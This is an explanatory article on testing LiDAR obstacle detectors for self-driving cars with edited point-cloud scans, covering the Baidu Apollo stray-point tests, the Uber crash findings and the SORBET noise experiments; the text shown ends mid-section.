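# Testing LiDAR obstacle detection in self-driving cars with edited scans

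## How a LiDAR detector works and how edited scans test it

A self-driving car must locate the vehicles, pedestrians and cyclists around it before it can plan a path between them. Many such cars rely on LiDAR (light detection and ranging), a sensor that sends out laser pulses and measures distance from how long each reflection takes to return. One sweep of the sensor produces a scan, a set of 3D points also called a "point cloud" or "frame". The detector, usually a neural network, takes a scan and returns a 3D box around each obstacle, with a class such as "car" and a confidence score.

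Developers normally grade a detector on a fixed collection of recorded scans in which people have marked the correct boxes, called the ground truth. A tester can also edit a recorded scan in a known way, such as by scattering noise over it, inserting a van or moving a parked car three metres down the road, and then check whether the detector's boxes change as they should. The 2018 tests of Baidu Apollo, an open-source driving system, were the first well-known use of this method on LiDAR data, and several research groups have since built tools around it. Judging their results requires some knowledge of how the system gets from laser pulses to boxes.

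### What a scan contains

Several of these test campaigns used scans from KITTI, a public dataset recorded on drives in the German city of Karlsruhe. Geiger, Lenz and colleagues describe the scanner in *Vision meets Robotics*. It sat on the roof of a station wagon and had 64 laser beams that rotated ten times a second, with a range of 120 m and a distance accuracy of 2 cm. Each rotation yields about 120,000 points, and each point is stored as four numbers, three for its position and one for the strength of the reflected light. The file does not mark which points belong to the same object, or whether a point belongs to an object.

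A LiDAR scanner's beams fan out at fixed angles, so far objects have many fewer points than near ones (Shi, Wang and Li, 2018, *PointRCNN*). The scanner used for KITTI has a horizontal step of 0.09 degrees and spreads its beams over 26.8 degrees vertically. If the beams are evenly spaced and every pulse returns, the rear of a car 1.6 m wide and 1.5 m high gets about 2,000 points at 10 m and about 80 at 50 m. These are upper limits, since some pulses never return, but the geometry alone reduces the count to one twenty-fifth at five times the distance.

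A laser pulse also stops at the first solid surface it hits, so every obstacle has a wedge of space behind it with no points. A pedestrian standing wholly inside that wedge is absent from the scan. An obstacle hides its own far side too. The scan of a car ahead typically shows its rear and perhaps one side, and the detector has to estimate the rest of the box from what cars looked like in its training data. Newer designs still have these problems. *PALIN* (2026), a paper on combining LiDAR with near-infrared images, lists sparse points at long range and hidden objects as weaknesses of detectors that use geometry alone.

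### From points to boxes

Neural networks for photographs take a full grid of pixels as input, but a LiDAR scan is an unordered list of points in mostly empty space. A detector therefore has to impose some order on the points, and most designs do this in one of three ways.

A point-based detector computes features (numbers that describe a point and its neighbourhood) directly for each point. PointRCNN, designed by Shi and colleagues, first labels every point as foreground (part of an obstacle) or background, then proposes a box from each foreground point. Where boxes overlap heavily, it keeps only the one with the highest confidence, and it keeps at most 100 boxes in total. It then gathers the points in and just around each remaining box, converts their coordinates to be relative to that box, and corrects the box's position, size and heading.

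A voxel-based detector divides space into small blocks, or voxels. To detect cars, *VoxelNet* (Zhou and Tuzel, 2017) uses about 1.4 million blocks, each 0.4 m high, 0.2 m wide and 0.2 m long. Typically more than 90% are empty. If a block holds more than 35 points, the software keeps a random 35. A small network computes features for each point in an occupied block and keeps the largest value of each feature across those points. Convolutions then recompute each block's features from those of its neighbours, combining the blocks into larger shapes. Finally, the detector compares each location with template boxes of typical car size in two orientations. For every template it outputs a probability and seven corrections: three for position, three for size and one for heading.

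Three-dimensional convolutions are slow. *PointPillars* (Lang, Vora and colleagues, 2018) avoids them by dividing only the ground plane into squares 0.16 m on a side and treating everything above each square as one vertical column, or pillar. A KITTI scan fills 6,000 to 9,000 pillars and leaves about 97% empty. Laying out the pillars' features on the ground plane produces a "pseudo-image" that an ordinary image network can process. Lang and colleagues reported a speed of 62 scans a second, compared with 4.4 for VoxelNet.

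Choosing among these designs mostly means trading detail against speed. Fine voxels preserve an object's 3D structure and improve detection but require a lot of computation, according to *3DPillars* (2025), while *Comprehensive Robustness Analysis of LiDAR-based 3D Object Detection in Autonomous Driving* (2026) still describes pillars as the more efficient balance of speed and accuracy. Point-based detectors keep exact positions, but much of their running time goes to sampling and grouping points. *PointLAM* (2026) describes the voxel-based approach as mainstream, and the survey *All You Need for Object Detection* (2025) treats hybrids of points and voxels as a separate family.

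A detected box depends on points outside it as well as inside, so editing the background of a scan can affect it. Shi and colleagues note that background points carry information about nearby boxes. In a voxel or pillar network, a single stray point can set the largest value of a feature in its cell, and the convolutions spread that change to surrounding cells. Most such changes are harmless, but a detector reports a box only when its confidence exceeds a threshold, so a very small edit can make it miss an obstacle whose confidence was barely above that threshold.

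### How benchmarks score a detector

A detected box counts as correct if it overlaps the true box enough. The standard measure of overlap is intersection over union (IoU), which is the volume the two boxes share divided by the total volume they cover. IoU ranges from 0 for boxes that don't overlap to 1 for identical boxes. KITTI's rules, on cvlibs' *Object Detection Evaluation 2012* (2012), require an overlap of at least 70% for cars and 50% for pedestrians and cyclists. Waymo's *3d detection* rules set the same thresholds for the company's own benchmark.

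Seventy per cent sounds lenient and is fairly strict. Take a car box 1.73 m wide and a detected box of the same size and heading, displaced sideways by a distance d. The length and height cancel out, which leaves

IoU = (1.73 − d) / (1.73 + d).

A displacement of 0.30 m gives 1.43 / 2.03, or about 0.70, so the car counts as detected. A displacement of 0.35 m gives 1.38 / 2.08, or about 0.66, so the car counts as missed, even though the detector has clearly found it. The change from detected to missed occurs at about 0.305 m.

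Errors in several directions compound. If the car is 3.9 m long and 1.5 m high, a box that is 15 cm off sideways, 20 cm off lengthwise and 10 cm too high has an IoU of about 0.68 and fails. Smaller obstacles allow less error, even under the looser rule. A pedestrian box 0.6 m wide falls below 0.5 once it is more than 20 cm off to the side. A count of "missed" obstacles can therefore mix cars the detector did not report at all with cars whose boxes shifted slightly. Readers need to know which of these a study counted.

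Average precision (AP) condenses the verdicts on all obstacles into one number. It rests on two fractions. Precision is the share of the detector's boxes that are right, and recall is the share of the annotated obstacles that it found. Lowering the confidence threshold usually raises recall and costs precision, so a detector has a whole curve of possible pairs. AP is the area under that curve. In the version that Gao, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-sensor Fusion Perception Systems*, take over from KITTI,

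AP = (1/40) × the sum of p(r) for r = 1/40, 2/40, …, 1,

where p(r) is the highest precision that the detector reaches at a recall of r or more.

Suppose a set of scans contains four cars and a detector returns five boxes. In order of decreasing confidence, the boxes are right, right, wrong, right and wrong. Precision is 1 up to a recall of 0.5, then 0.75 up to a recall of 0.75. The detector misses the fourth car, so the last ten of the 40 recall levels contribute nothing. AP is (20 × 1 + 10 × 0.75 + 10 × 0) / 40, or about 0.69.

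KITTI used 11 recall levels instead of 40 until October 2019, and published scores do not all use the same version. *Evaluating the Robustness of LiDAR-based 3D Obstacles Detection* (Pham, Yang and Yang, 2024) uses the older version. For cars of moderate difficulty, it lists scores of 77% for PointPillars, 79% for PointRCNN and 88% for TED, a detector from 2023.

### What an average score leaves out

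KITTI's 3D benchmark has 7,481 scans for training and 7,518 for testing, according to cvlibs' *Object Detection Evaluation*. A detector's score on such a set is a good summary of how it does on similar scenes, but a poor guide to scenes the set lacks. Geiger and colleagues recorded on five days in September and October 2011, all in daytime, and listed night, tunnels, fog and rain as things to record later. Ordinary obstacles are also unevenly represented. The 3,769 annotated scans that researchers commonly hold back for evaluation contain 16,895 vehicles and 893 cyclists. A situation that occurs in three of those scans barely changes the average, however badly the detector handles it.

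The scoring rules further limit which obstacles count. KITTI sorts obstacles into easy, moderate and hard by their height in the accompanying camera image and by how much of them is hidden or cut off. It ranks detectors on the moderate ones. No category includes obstacles less than 25 pixels tall. Waymo leaves out annotated boxes that contain no LiDAR points.

AP also does not measure whether detections are stable under small changes. Obstacles with IoUs of 0.71 and 0.95 both count as found, even though the first would no longer count after a slight disturbance. On the road, a new scan arrives every tenth of a second, and each brings such disturbances as the car moves and the sensor's errors vary. KITTI's detection set consists of separate scans, so it cannot show a box that flickers on and off in a sequence.

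AP also doesn't measure speed. Its calculation ignores when the boxes arrive, so a detector isn't penalized for taking longer than the 100 milliseconds per scan that a system running at ten scans a second allows. *ADPerf* (Pham, Costa and colleagues, 2025) uses this limit as its example. KITTI's leaderboard lists each entry's running time but doesn't use it in the ranking.

### From seed scan to verdict

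All the test campaigns in the following sections share one procedure, whatever they edit:

1. The tester picks a seed scan, a recorded scan that usually comes with annotations.
2. A mutation operator, which is a rule for editing, changes the scan. Most operators have parameters, often random ones, such as the number of noise points or the position of a new car.
3. The detector processes the result, the mutated scan. In many campaigns it processes the seed scan as well.
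4. An oracle, the rule that separates right outputs from wrong ones, compares the boxes with what the edit should have led to.
5. The tester records a verdict, pass or failure, and moves on to the next scan or the next operator.

A computer can run this loop thousands of times without supervision, provided that step 4 needs no human. Step 4 is hard to automate because of what software testers call the oracle problem, the lack of a practical way to tell whether an output is correct. A program that sorts names doesn't have this problem, because anyone can check the order. A detector's output on a new scan has no comparable check, because the correct boxes are what the detector is there to compute. To verify them, a person has to find the obstacles among some 120,000 points. People did this once for the seed scans, but nobody will repeat it for every edited copy.

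One way to get the ground truth for a mutated scan is to work it out from the seed scan's annotations and the edit, since the tester knows both. If the edit only jitters points by a centimetre or two, the old boxes remain valid. If it moves a car, the car's box moves by the same amount. The tester then applies the same IoU test to the detector's output as on a benchmark. Gao and colleagues distinguish three kinds of failure: an annotated obstacle that no detected box touches, a detected box that touches no annotated obstacle, and a detected box that overlaps its obstacle too little. Their IoU threshold is 0.5 for all classes. At that threshold, a car box 1.73 m wide can be up to 58 cm off to the side and still pass, nearly twice what KITTI's rule for cars allows, so failure counts from studies with different thresholds can't be compared directly.

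An edit can make the carried-over annotation an unfair standard for the detector. Suppose an operator deletes all but three points of a distant car. The annotation still marks a car there, so the oracle reports a failure if the detector misses it, but it is hard to call that a detector error when so little of the car is left in the scan.

The other answer, a metamorphic relation, needs no ground truth. It states how the output should change, or stay the same, when the input changes in a known way. In the textbook example, a tester who does not know the sine of 1.2 can still check that a sine program returns the same value for 1.2 and π − 1.2. If the values differ, the program is wrong. For a detector, the tester compares the boxes on the seed scan with those on the mutated scan. This works on any recording, annotated or not, which saves the cost of annotation.

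It is also weaker, because a detector that misses a pedestrian both before and after the edit still satisfies the relation. And when a box disappears after the edit, the oracle shows only that at least one of the two outputs is wrong. The detector may have lost a real car, or the box on the seed scan may have been a false detection that the noise removed. Some detectors also behave randomly. Pham and colleagues ran PointRCNN repeatedly on identical KITTI data and found that its total of detected obstacles varied by four to seven between runs. A sound comparison has to allow for differences of that size before attributing any change to the edit.

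### Three basic edits and their expected outputs

An invented scene shows how the operator and oracle work together. A seed scan contains a car 20 m ahead in the same lane and a cyclist 12 m ahead on the right. The detector returns two boxes on this scan, both correct. D(s) denotes the boxes that the detector returns on a scan s.

*Noise.* The operator shifts every point by a random amount of at most 2 cm to produce a scan s′. Neither obstacle has meaningfully moved, so D(s′) should nearly equal D(s), with a car and a cyclist each within a few centimetres of its original position. The tester has to decide how large a difference to allow. If the cyclist's box is missing from D(s′), the test has found a failure under either kind of oracle.

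The operator can also add an obstacle, for example by inserting the points of a van in the left lane, 30 m ahead. The detector should then output the two old boxes and a third around the van. This expectation holds only if a real van could have produced those points. Gao and colleagues require an inserted object to stand on the road with a plausible heading, avoid colliding with anything already there, and have the right point density for its distance. The operator must also delete the points behind the van that it would have hidden. If the van would completely hide an obstacle in the seed scan, the oracle must drop that obstacle's box from the expected output, or it will report failures that are not the detector's fault.

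In the moved-obstacle test, the operator pushes the car 3 m further away, from 20 m to 23 m. The car's box should move by 3 m and the cyclist's box should stay put. The expected relation is D(T(s)) = T(D(s)), where T shifts the car's points on the left side and its box on the right. This edit is the most demanding of the three. At 23 m the car should have about a quarter fewer points than at 20 m. Its shadow has to move with it, and the road where the shadow used to lie needs points that the laser never recorded. An operator that just shifts the car's points by 3 m leaves a car that is too dense for its distance and a patch of missing road. If the detector then fails, the cause may be these artefacts rather than the new position.

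Any failure on an edited scan is evidence of how the detector would perform on the road only to the extent that a real sensor could have produced that scan. Test campaigns differ considerably in how much effort went into making the scans realistic.

### Neighbouring methods

"Mutation testing" has an older meaning in software engineering, which is easy to confuse with the newer one because both use the term "mutation operators". In the older sense, testers alter a program to evaluate its test suite. *Towards Safety-Aware Mutation Testing for Autonomous Driving Systems* (Shin, 2026) gives the example of replacing a plus sign with a minus sign in the source code. Each altered copy is called a "mutant", and the test suite "kills" it if some test behaves differently on the mutant than on the original. Surviving mutants point to faults the suite would miss.

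Researchers have extended the idea to neural networks by perturbing their weights, removing neurons or manipulating the training data. Shin proposes also corrupting the messages between a driving system's modules, for instance by deleting a detected object from the list sent to the planning software. Testing with edited scans instead changes the scans and leaves the detector as it is, and a failure counts against the detector.

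Adversarial attacks change the data in ways optimised against a particular model. The attacker searches, often over many steps, for the alteration that does the most damage. Pham and colleagues contrast their tool ADPerf with SlowLidar, an attack designed to slow a detector down. SlowLidar alters 3,000 points in each of several optimisation steps, whereas ADPerf makes fewer than 670 modifications in a single step and uses no knowledge of the detector's internal stages.

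A successful attack proves that a harmful input exists, but it gives little information about how often a car would meet one without an adversary. Random, realistic edits give a failure rate, which is meaningful if the edits resemble what happens on the road. Some test tools, including the one by Gao and colleagues, fall between these two approaches. They use a score to steer their edits towards harder cases, so their failure rates do not estimate how often the detector fails in traffic.

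Testers can also edit a simulated scene instead of a recorded scan. *Perception-Guided Fuzzing for Simulated Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems* (Pham, Yang and Yang, 2024) presents SimsV, a tool that adds, removes, swaps, moves or rotates simulated obstacles or changes their velocity. The simulator then generates new sensor data and ground truth, so testers don't have to correct point densities and shadows. However, every point in the resulting scan is synthetic, while an edited recording keeps the real street around the edit.

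## Random points outside the road: the 2018 tests of Baidu Apollo

Early in 2018, software-testing researchers Zhou and Sun tried the simplest of these edits, adding noise, on Baidu Apollo's LiDAR obstacle detector. *Metamorphic Testing of Driverless Cars* (Zhou and Sun, 2019) reports that adding as few as ten stray points outside the drivable area, to scans of more than 100,000 points, could make the detector stop detecting an obstacle on the road. Zhou and Sun sent Baidu a bug report on 10 March 2018, eight days before an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona. Their article opens with that crash.

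### Apollo's pipeline and the relation tested

The first stage of Apollo's LiDAR software was a filter that used a detailed map to find the region of interest (ROI), the road surfaces and junctions where a car can drive. The filter laid a grid of 25 cm cells over the map, out to 70 m from the sensor, and marked each cell as inside or outside the ROI. It then found which cell each LiDAR point fell in. According to Apollo's *3D Obstacle Perception*, this removes background objects such as buildings and trees.

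The second stage was a neural network that worked on a view from above, divided into a grid of 512 by 512 cells. The grid reached 60 m from the sensor, so each cell was about 23 cm wide. The software described each cell by eight numbers: the greatest height of its points, the intensity of the highest point, the mean height, the mean intensity, the number of points, the cell's direction and distance from the sensor, and whether it held any points. The network used these numbers to estimate how likely each cell was to belong to an obstacle, and that obstacle's centre, height and class. The software then grouped cells with the same estimated centre and discarded groups with very low confidence or fewer than three points.

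A box builder then fitted the box with the smallest ground area around each group. In the full system, a tracker next linked obstacles from one scan to the next, and another step smoothed their classes over time. Zhou and Sun tested only the filter, the network and the box builder, which they considered the most critical parts. They left out the tracker, the class smoothing, the radar and the fusion of radar with LiDAR.

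Their metamorphic relation follows from Baidu's description of the filter. Take a scan A and a copy A′ that differs only in a small number of extra points outside the ROI. If O and O′ are the sets of obstacles that the software detects in A and A′, then

O ⊆ O′.

The software must still detect every obstacle it found before the edit. Zhou and Sun argue that the extra points could represent particles in the air or sensor noise. Their extreme example is an insect 100 m away, which should not affect whether the software detects a pedestrian in front of the car.

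The relation is lenient in allowing new obstacles to appear. The edit adds nothing inside the ROI, and the software reports obstacles only there, so a new box would normally be an error too. Checking the stricter relation O = O′ would have caught such errors.

### Three thousand edited scans

The recordings came from Baidu, in a demonstration file that included scans its engineers had made on the morning of 6 September 2017 with a 64-beam Velodyne LiDAR. Zhou and Sun ran three series of tests, with n = 10, 100 and 1,000 added points. For each series they drew 1,000 scans at random and did the following with each one:

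1. They ran the software on the seed scan to obtain its ROI and its obstacles, O.
2. They scattered n points at random in the space outside the ROI. Each point got a random height between the lowest and highest points of the scan, and they chose its reflected intensity in a similar way.
3. They ran the software on the mutated scan to obtain O′.
4. They recorded a violation if O′ contained fewer obstacles than O.

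The software reported fewer obstacles in 27 of the 1,000 scans (2.7%) with ten added points, in 121 (12.1%) with 100, and in 335 (33.5%) with 1,000. Even adding 1,000 points increased the number of points in a scan by no more than about 1%.

Apollo sorted obstacles into cars, pedestrians, cyclists and "unknown", and Zhou and Sun also compared the counts within each class. They found violations in all four, at the highest rate for cars, followed by pedestrians, cyclists and unknown objects. This ranking doesn't show that cars are the easiest obstacles to lose, because the rates are shares of scans, and a class with more obstacles per scan has more chances to lose one. The count of cars also falls when the software relabels a car as "unknown", even though it still reports an obstacle there.

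The article illustrates two of the failures. In one, Apollo stopped detecting three cars inside the ROI after Zhou and Sun added 1,000 points outside it. In the other, it missed a pedestrian after they added only ten points.

The smaller effect would barely change the score on an accuracy benchmark. If each scan has ten obstacles and the software stops detecting one of them in 2.7% of scans, recall falls by 0.27 percentage points. Standard test scans also would not contain the stray points.

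### What a falling count means

Zhou and Sun compared the numbers of obstacles because that was easier to implement than checking the relation itself. If O is a subset of O′, then O′ has at least as many members as O. A lower count therefore proves that the relation failed, but the relation can also fail when the count stays the same or rises.

The most serious case of this kind is a swap, in which the edit makes the software lose a pedestrian and report a non-existent obstacle elsewhere. The total stays the same, so the test passes. Comparing totals can also miss a box that moves into the next lane or a pedestrian relabelled as a car. The 33.5% is therefore a lower bound on how often the full relation failed in those scans. To catch these errors, a tester has to match each old box with a new one, for example by IoU.

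However, an obstacle may not have become invisible in every violation. Apollo builds obstacles by grouping cells, and a small change in the network's output could join two neighbouring groups into one. Two cars parked close together would then become one long box, which lowers the count by one even though both cars are still marked as occupied space. Zhou and Sun also didn't compare the output with annotations, so some of the lost obstacles may have been false detections in the seed scan. The published examples show losses that look real, but the article doesn't break down the 483 violations into vanished, merged and false obstacles.

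### No repeat run of the same scan

A tester can separate the effect of the added points from run-to-run variation by running the software twice on each unedited scan and counting how often it detects fewer obstacles the second time. Zhou and Sun do not report doing this.

Driving software in general is prone to such variation. *Delta Debugging for Cyber-Physical Systems with Flaky Test Executions* (2026) cites evidence that the same simulated driving test can pass on one run and fail on another, and attributes such variation partly to the order and delay of messages between software modules. Those tests cover whole driving systems, which have many more sources of variation than a detector, but PointRCNN's totals also varied between runs. None of the steps in Apollo's documentation is random, so its output may have varied little or not at all, but only a repeat run could have shown that.

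The three series provide a partial substitute. Run-to-run variation does not depend on how many points the tester adds, so it should contribute about the same amount to each series. That amount is at most roughly 2.7 percentage points, the whole rate with ten added points, give or take about one percentage point of sampling error. At least 30 of the 33.5 percentage points in the largest series must therefore come from the added points. The headline claim about ten points is much less secure, because run-to-run variation could in principle explain the whole rate.

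If every added point had the same independent chance of causing a violation, a rate of 2.7% for ten points would imply about 24% for 100 points and 94% for 1,000. The measured rates are far lower. A constant background rate would produce this flattening, but so would differences between scans, if some contained an obstacle just above the detection threshold and others contained only obvious ones. The way the rate grows therefore doesn't show which explanation is right.

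All the scans also came from one demonstration file. Scans recorded a tenth of a second apart are nearly identical, so 1,000 of them contain fewer than 1,000 independent situations. The percentages describe these recordings and can't be read as rates for driving in general.

### Why points outside the filter could matter

The rise from 2.7% to 33.5% suggests that many of the added points reached the network. If the filter had removed them before the network received the scan, adding them would not have changed the network's input.

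Baidu's documentation contains a likely explanation. According to the text, the software passes only the points inside the ROI to the network, but the settings table further down includes an option called "use_full_cloud". When it is on, the software computes the eight numbers for each cell from all points in the original scan, including those outside the ROI. Its listed default is "true". With this setting, the filter limits where the software may report obstacles, but not what the network receives.

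A single stray point can change six of a cell's eight numbers. If the tester adds a point 3 m above the ground in an empty cell beside the road, the cell becomes occupied, its point count rises from 0 to 1, and its two height values and two intensity values change. As in other grid-based detectors, the convolutions can carry this change to cells on the road and push a borderline obstacle below the threshold.

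This is an inference, because the documentation is undated and Zhou and Sun do not report which setting they used. If the option was off, few explanations remain besides run-to-run variation and errors at the edge of the ROI, where a 25 cm cell can lie partly on the road.

The insect is a poor illustration because, with the same settings, the network's grid extends only 60 m from the sensor to the front, rear and sides. A point 100 m away falls outside the grid and cannot influence the result. The harmful points were probably much closer. Zhou and Sun justify the relation by referring to particles far from the ROI, but their procedure required only that a point lie outside it, so a point could land just beyond the kerb, a few centimetres from a parked car.

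A real LiDAR is also unlikely to produce these scans. Points scattered at random can lie behind a wall, where no pulse could have reached them. A real particle in the beam would also often block the pulse from reaching the object behind it, but Zhou and Sun did not remove the recorded point behind each added one. A later tool, *FuzzSense* (2025), places its added LiDAR points on a plane at a set distance so that none hides another, but it ignores the recorded points, so an added point can still end up behind a real wall.

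Whatever the filter does, the software should not miss a car on the road because of a few points beside the road. But the 2.7% and 33.5% are failure rates for scans with a certain number of artificial points added, and the experiment did not measure how often real scans include such points.

### Baidu's reply and the later versions

Zhou and Sun reported the error as issue 3341 in Apollo's public bug tracker. Baidu's Apollo team replied late on 19 March, about a day after the Uber crash. It wrote "It might happen" and suggested fine-tuning the models with data augmentation, which means adding altered copies of existing scans to the training data. Zhou and Sun treat the reply as confirmation of the error and point out that the scans that triggered it could serve as such training data. The quoted reply gives no cause, and the article reports no fix.

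Augmentation would train the network to tolerate stray points. If the "use_full_cloud" setting was responsible, Baidu could also have turned it off, so that the network received no points outside the ROI. But that could have made detection less accurate, because background points can help a detector interpret what is near them, and a network trained on full scans might do worse on filtered ones.

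It is unclear how closely the tested software matched the software in Baidu's cars. Zhou and Sun describe it as the onboard software of Baidu's self-driving vehicles, but according to Apollo's documentation, the network supplied with Apollo is a sample for experiments only. The cars may have used the public code with a different trained network, and the failures depend on both the code and the network.

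Baidu has since replaced that network. Apollo's *Lidar Perception* names PointPillars as the main detection method, and its edition for version 7.0 introduces a modified form, Mask-Pillars, with higher recall. The 2018 results can't show whether a new design shares the old weakness. Pham and colleagues later included an Apollo detector in tests with much smaller disturbances, of less than two centimetres.

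The rest of the system can reduce the effect of such errors. In *Characterizing Perception Module Performance and Robustness in Production-Scale Autonomous Driving System*, Toschi, Sanic and colleagues tested Apollo 3.5 by deleting 25% or 50% of the LiDAR points, or by shifting points at random with a standard deviation of 10 cm. They compared the detected obstacles with those from the unaltered data, counting a match if the IoU exceeded 0.5. Fusing the LiDAR results with camera results reduced the loss of accuracy, but LiDAR noise still harmed the fused output more than camera noise did, because Apollo relied heavily on LiDAR. Toschi and colleagues did not add stray points, so their result doesn't directly apply to Zhou and Sun's failures, but it indicates that the car may still detect an obstacle that is missing from the LiDAR output.

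### What happened in the Uber crash

Zhou and Sun cite the Uber crash to ask whether driving software could misinterpret LiDAR data and miss a pedestrian. They acknowledge that they had no access to Uber's system. They connect the crash to their Apollo tests because the police video appeared to show that the car had not detected the pedestrian, Elaine Herzberg, and because Apollo used the same type of Velodyne LiDAR as Uber's car.

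The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents, published its findings eight months after the article appeared. The timeline in NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) shows that Uber's software had detected her well before the impact:

| Seconds before impact | Output or action of Uber's system |
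|---|---|
| 5.6 | Radar detects Herzberg; the software classifies her as a vehicle |
| 5.2 | LiDAR detects her as an unknown object, "other" |
| 4.2 | The class changes to vehicle |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | The class alternates between vehicle and other |
| 2.6 | The class changes to bicycle |
| 1.5 | The class changes to other; the software plans to steer around her |
| 1.2 | The class changes to bicycle, now in the car's path; the software recognises an emergency and suppresses braking for one second |
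| 0.2 | An alarm sounds and the software plans a gradual slowdown |

The LiDAR first detected Herzberg roughly 100 m from the car, near the limit of its stated range. The system tracked her until the collision and reported no sensor failure, but it did not correctly predict her path. Whenever the software changed her classification, it ignored her earlier positions, so it treated her as either standing still or travelling along the neighbouring lane. It never classified her as a pedestrian, and Uber had not designed it to allow for people crossing away from a crosswalk.

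Uber had also programmed the one-second braking delay to avoid sudden stops for false alarms, and relied on the operator to intervene. NTSB concluded that the probable cause was the operator's failure to watch the road while distracted by her phone, and named Uber's inadequate safety culture as a contributing factor. After the crash, Uber changed the software to keep an object's history when its class changes and removed the braking delay. When Uber replayed the sensor data through a later version with these changes, the software classified Herzberg correctly 4.5 seconds before the original time of impact and began braking more than four seconds before impact, according to NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*.

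The crash therefore does not support Zhou and Sun's finding. In the failure they found, stray points elsewhere make an obstacle disappear from the output, which did not happen in Tempe. The shared sensor does not connect the two cases either, because the fault they found was in Baidu's software. The crash did involve an unstable output, but the instability would not have shown up in their overall count, because the number of obstacles can stay the same while the class of one of them keeps changing.

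## Errors within the sensor's specification: SORBET

A working LiDAR misjudges distances by a few centimetres, but it is unlikely to produce the stray points that Zhou and Sun scattered beside the road. Pham, Yang and Yang, in *On the Robustness Evaluation of 3D Obstacle Detection Against Specifications*, therefore based most of their edits on the data sheets of real sensors, which put the distance error at up to 2 cm for the Velodyne HDL-32E, 5 cm for the HDL-64E and 10 cm for the Ouster OS2. Every scan contains errors of this kind, so they should hardly affect a detector's boxes.

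Pham and colleagues presented SORBET, the tool that applies the edits and measures their effects, at a software-engineering conference in Seoul in November 2025. In their most quoted results, shifts of at most 2 cm changed the number of detected obstacles by up to 17.5%, and removing points from obstacles reduced it by up to 23.5%. Both figures come from PointRCNN and need some qualification.

### What SORBET changes in a scan

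The basic edit imitates errors in measured distance. It moves a point from p to p + δ, where the length of δ in three dimensions is at most 2 cm. Pham and colleagues chose the smallest error in the data sheets, on the grounds that larger ones would only have stronger effects. The shifts follow a uniform, a Gaussian or a Laplacian distribution, and SORBET applies them in three ways:

- to the whole scan, which has 100,000 to 120,000 points;
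- only to the points inside annotated obstacles, which make up about 1.5% of the scan;
- to the same obstacle points, but all in one direction (forwards, backwards, left, right, up or down), as a badly calibrated sensor might do.

Another edit removes one point in 10,000, either from the whole scan (ten to twelve points) or from the obstacles (one or two points at most). Pham and colleagues took the rate from a sensor manual and call the edit "false positive". A false positive is an extra point where there is no object, so removing points tests the opposite error.

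A third group of edits imitates the effects of colour and material. Dark surfaces reflect less laser light than bright ones, so fewer pulses return from them. To imitate a change from white to black, SORBET deletes a random 60% of the points on every annotated obstacle. For a change from blue to white, it copies 67% of an obstacle's points and places each copy within 2 cm of the original.

The last edit makes the error grow with distance. It shifts an obstacle's points by 2.5 cm if the obstacle is up to 30 m away, by 4 cm between 30 and 60 m, and by 8 cm beyond that. These values come from the precision of the Ouster OS2 on a surface that reflects 10% of the light.

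### Five detectors and two counts

Pham and colleagues applied 15 edits, one at a time, to each of KITTI's 3,769 evaluation scans, which gave 56,535 edited scans. They left out nuScenes because its 32-beam scans have fewer points, and PointPillars and Apollo detected too little in them even without edits.

Pham and colleagues ran five detectors on the scans. PointPillars, PointRCNN and TED score 77%, 79% and 88% for cars on the benchmark. The fourth, Voxel R-CNN, is a voxel-based detector from 2020 that scores 85%. The fifth is the segmentation network of Apollo 5.5, for which they list no benchmark score. TED and Voxel R-CNN detect only cars. PointPillars and PointRCNN also detect pedestrians and cyclists, with much lower scores (52% and 54% for pedestrians). On the unedited scans, the five detectors found between 9,777 and 13,296 of almost 20,000 annotated obstacles.

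SORBET uses two main measures. The first is how much the edit changes the number of detected obstacles, under KITTI's usual IoU thresholds. The second is the number of boxes displaced by more than 0.1 m along any axis, which is five times the largest basic shift. The second measure considers every box whose IoU with its annotated obstacle is at least 0.25, so it also covers obstacles that the benchmark would score as missed.

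The table gives both measures as percentages, with the change in detections before the slash and the displaced boxes after it. For the 2 cm errors, each figure is the highest across the three noise distributions. The row for removed points comes from the 2024 version of the paper.

| Edit | PointPillars | PointRCNN | Voxel R-CNN | TED | Apollo 5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 2 cm, whole scan | 9.6 / 4.5 | 17.5 / 19.1 | 6.4 / 7.4 | 3.1 / 1.7 | 6.8 / 16.0 |
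| Up to 2 cm, obstacles only | 3.2 / 2.3 | 10.8 / 14.8 | 4.5 / 4.5 | 2.0 / 0.6 | 4.0 / 13.2 |
| Up to 2 cm, obstacles, one direction | 3.4 / 5.3 | 11.7 / 21.1 | 5.9 / 6.3 | 2.0 / 0.7 | 4.1 / 13.4 |
| One obstacle point in 10,000 removed | 0 / 0 | 0.1 / 0.1 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 2.5 / 12.5 |
| 60% fewer points on obstacles | 20.8 / 32.1 | 23.5 / 28.1 | 15.0 / 26.8 | 9.8 / 10.4 | 20.1 / 28.4 |
| 67% more points on obstacles | 4.0 / 4.2 | 13.2 / 20.2 | 5.2 / 6.7 | 1.8 / 0.7 | 4.1 / 14.2 |
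| Error growing with distance | 6.3 / 6.8 | 13.7 / 22.3 | 8.6 / 13.9 | 3.9 / 3.4 | 6.6 / 14.0 |

PointRCNN and PointPillars differ by little more than one point of average precision on the benchmark for cars, but 2 cm of noise over the whole scan displaces four times as many of PointRCNN's boxes as of PointPillars'. A developer who compared only average precision would miss this difference. It probably arises because PointRCNN computes its features from the exact positions of individual points, while PointPillars first sorts the points into columns 16 cm wide, and most points stay in the same column after a 2 cm shift.

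TED is the most stable detector on nearly every edit. Pham and colleagues attribute this to its use of additional depth information. In the 2024 version they also pointed out that TED detects only cars, which are larger than pedestrians and so easier to keep detecting. Detecting only cars can't be the whole explanation, because Voxel R-CNN does too, and it loses 15.0% when the obstacles have fewer points, compared with 9.8% for TED.

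For all five detectors, adding noise to the whole scan changed more detections than adding it only to the obstacles. This fits the earlier claim that a box depends on the points around the obstacle as well as those on it.

### Changed is not the same as lost

Pham and colleagues describe the 17.5% for PointRCNN as a change in the number of obstacles detected, and their measure does not show whether the number rose or fell. With 67% more points on the obstacles, they found slightly better detection than on the unedited scans, yet the table shows changes of 1.8% to 13.2%. The removal of 60% of the points is the only case in which they clearly state that the number fell.

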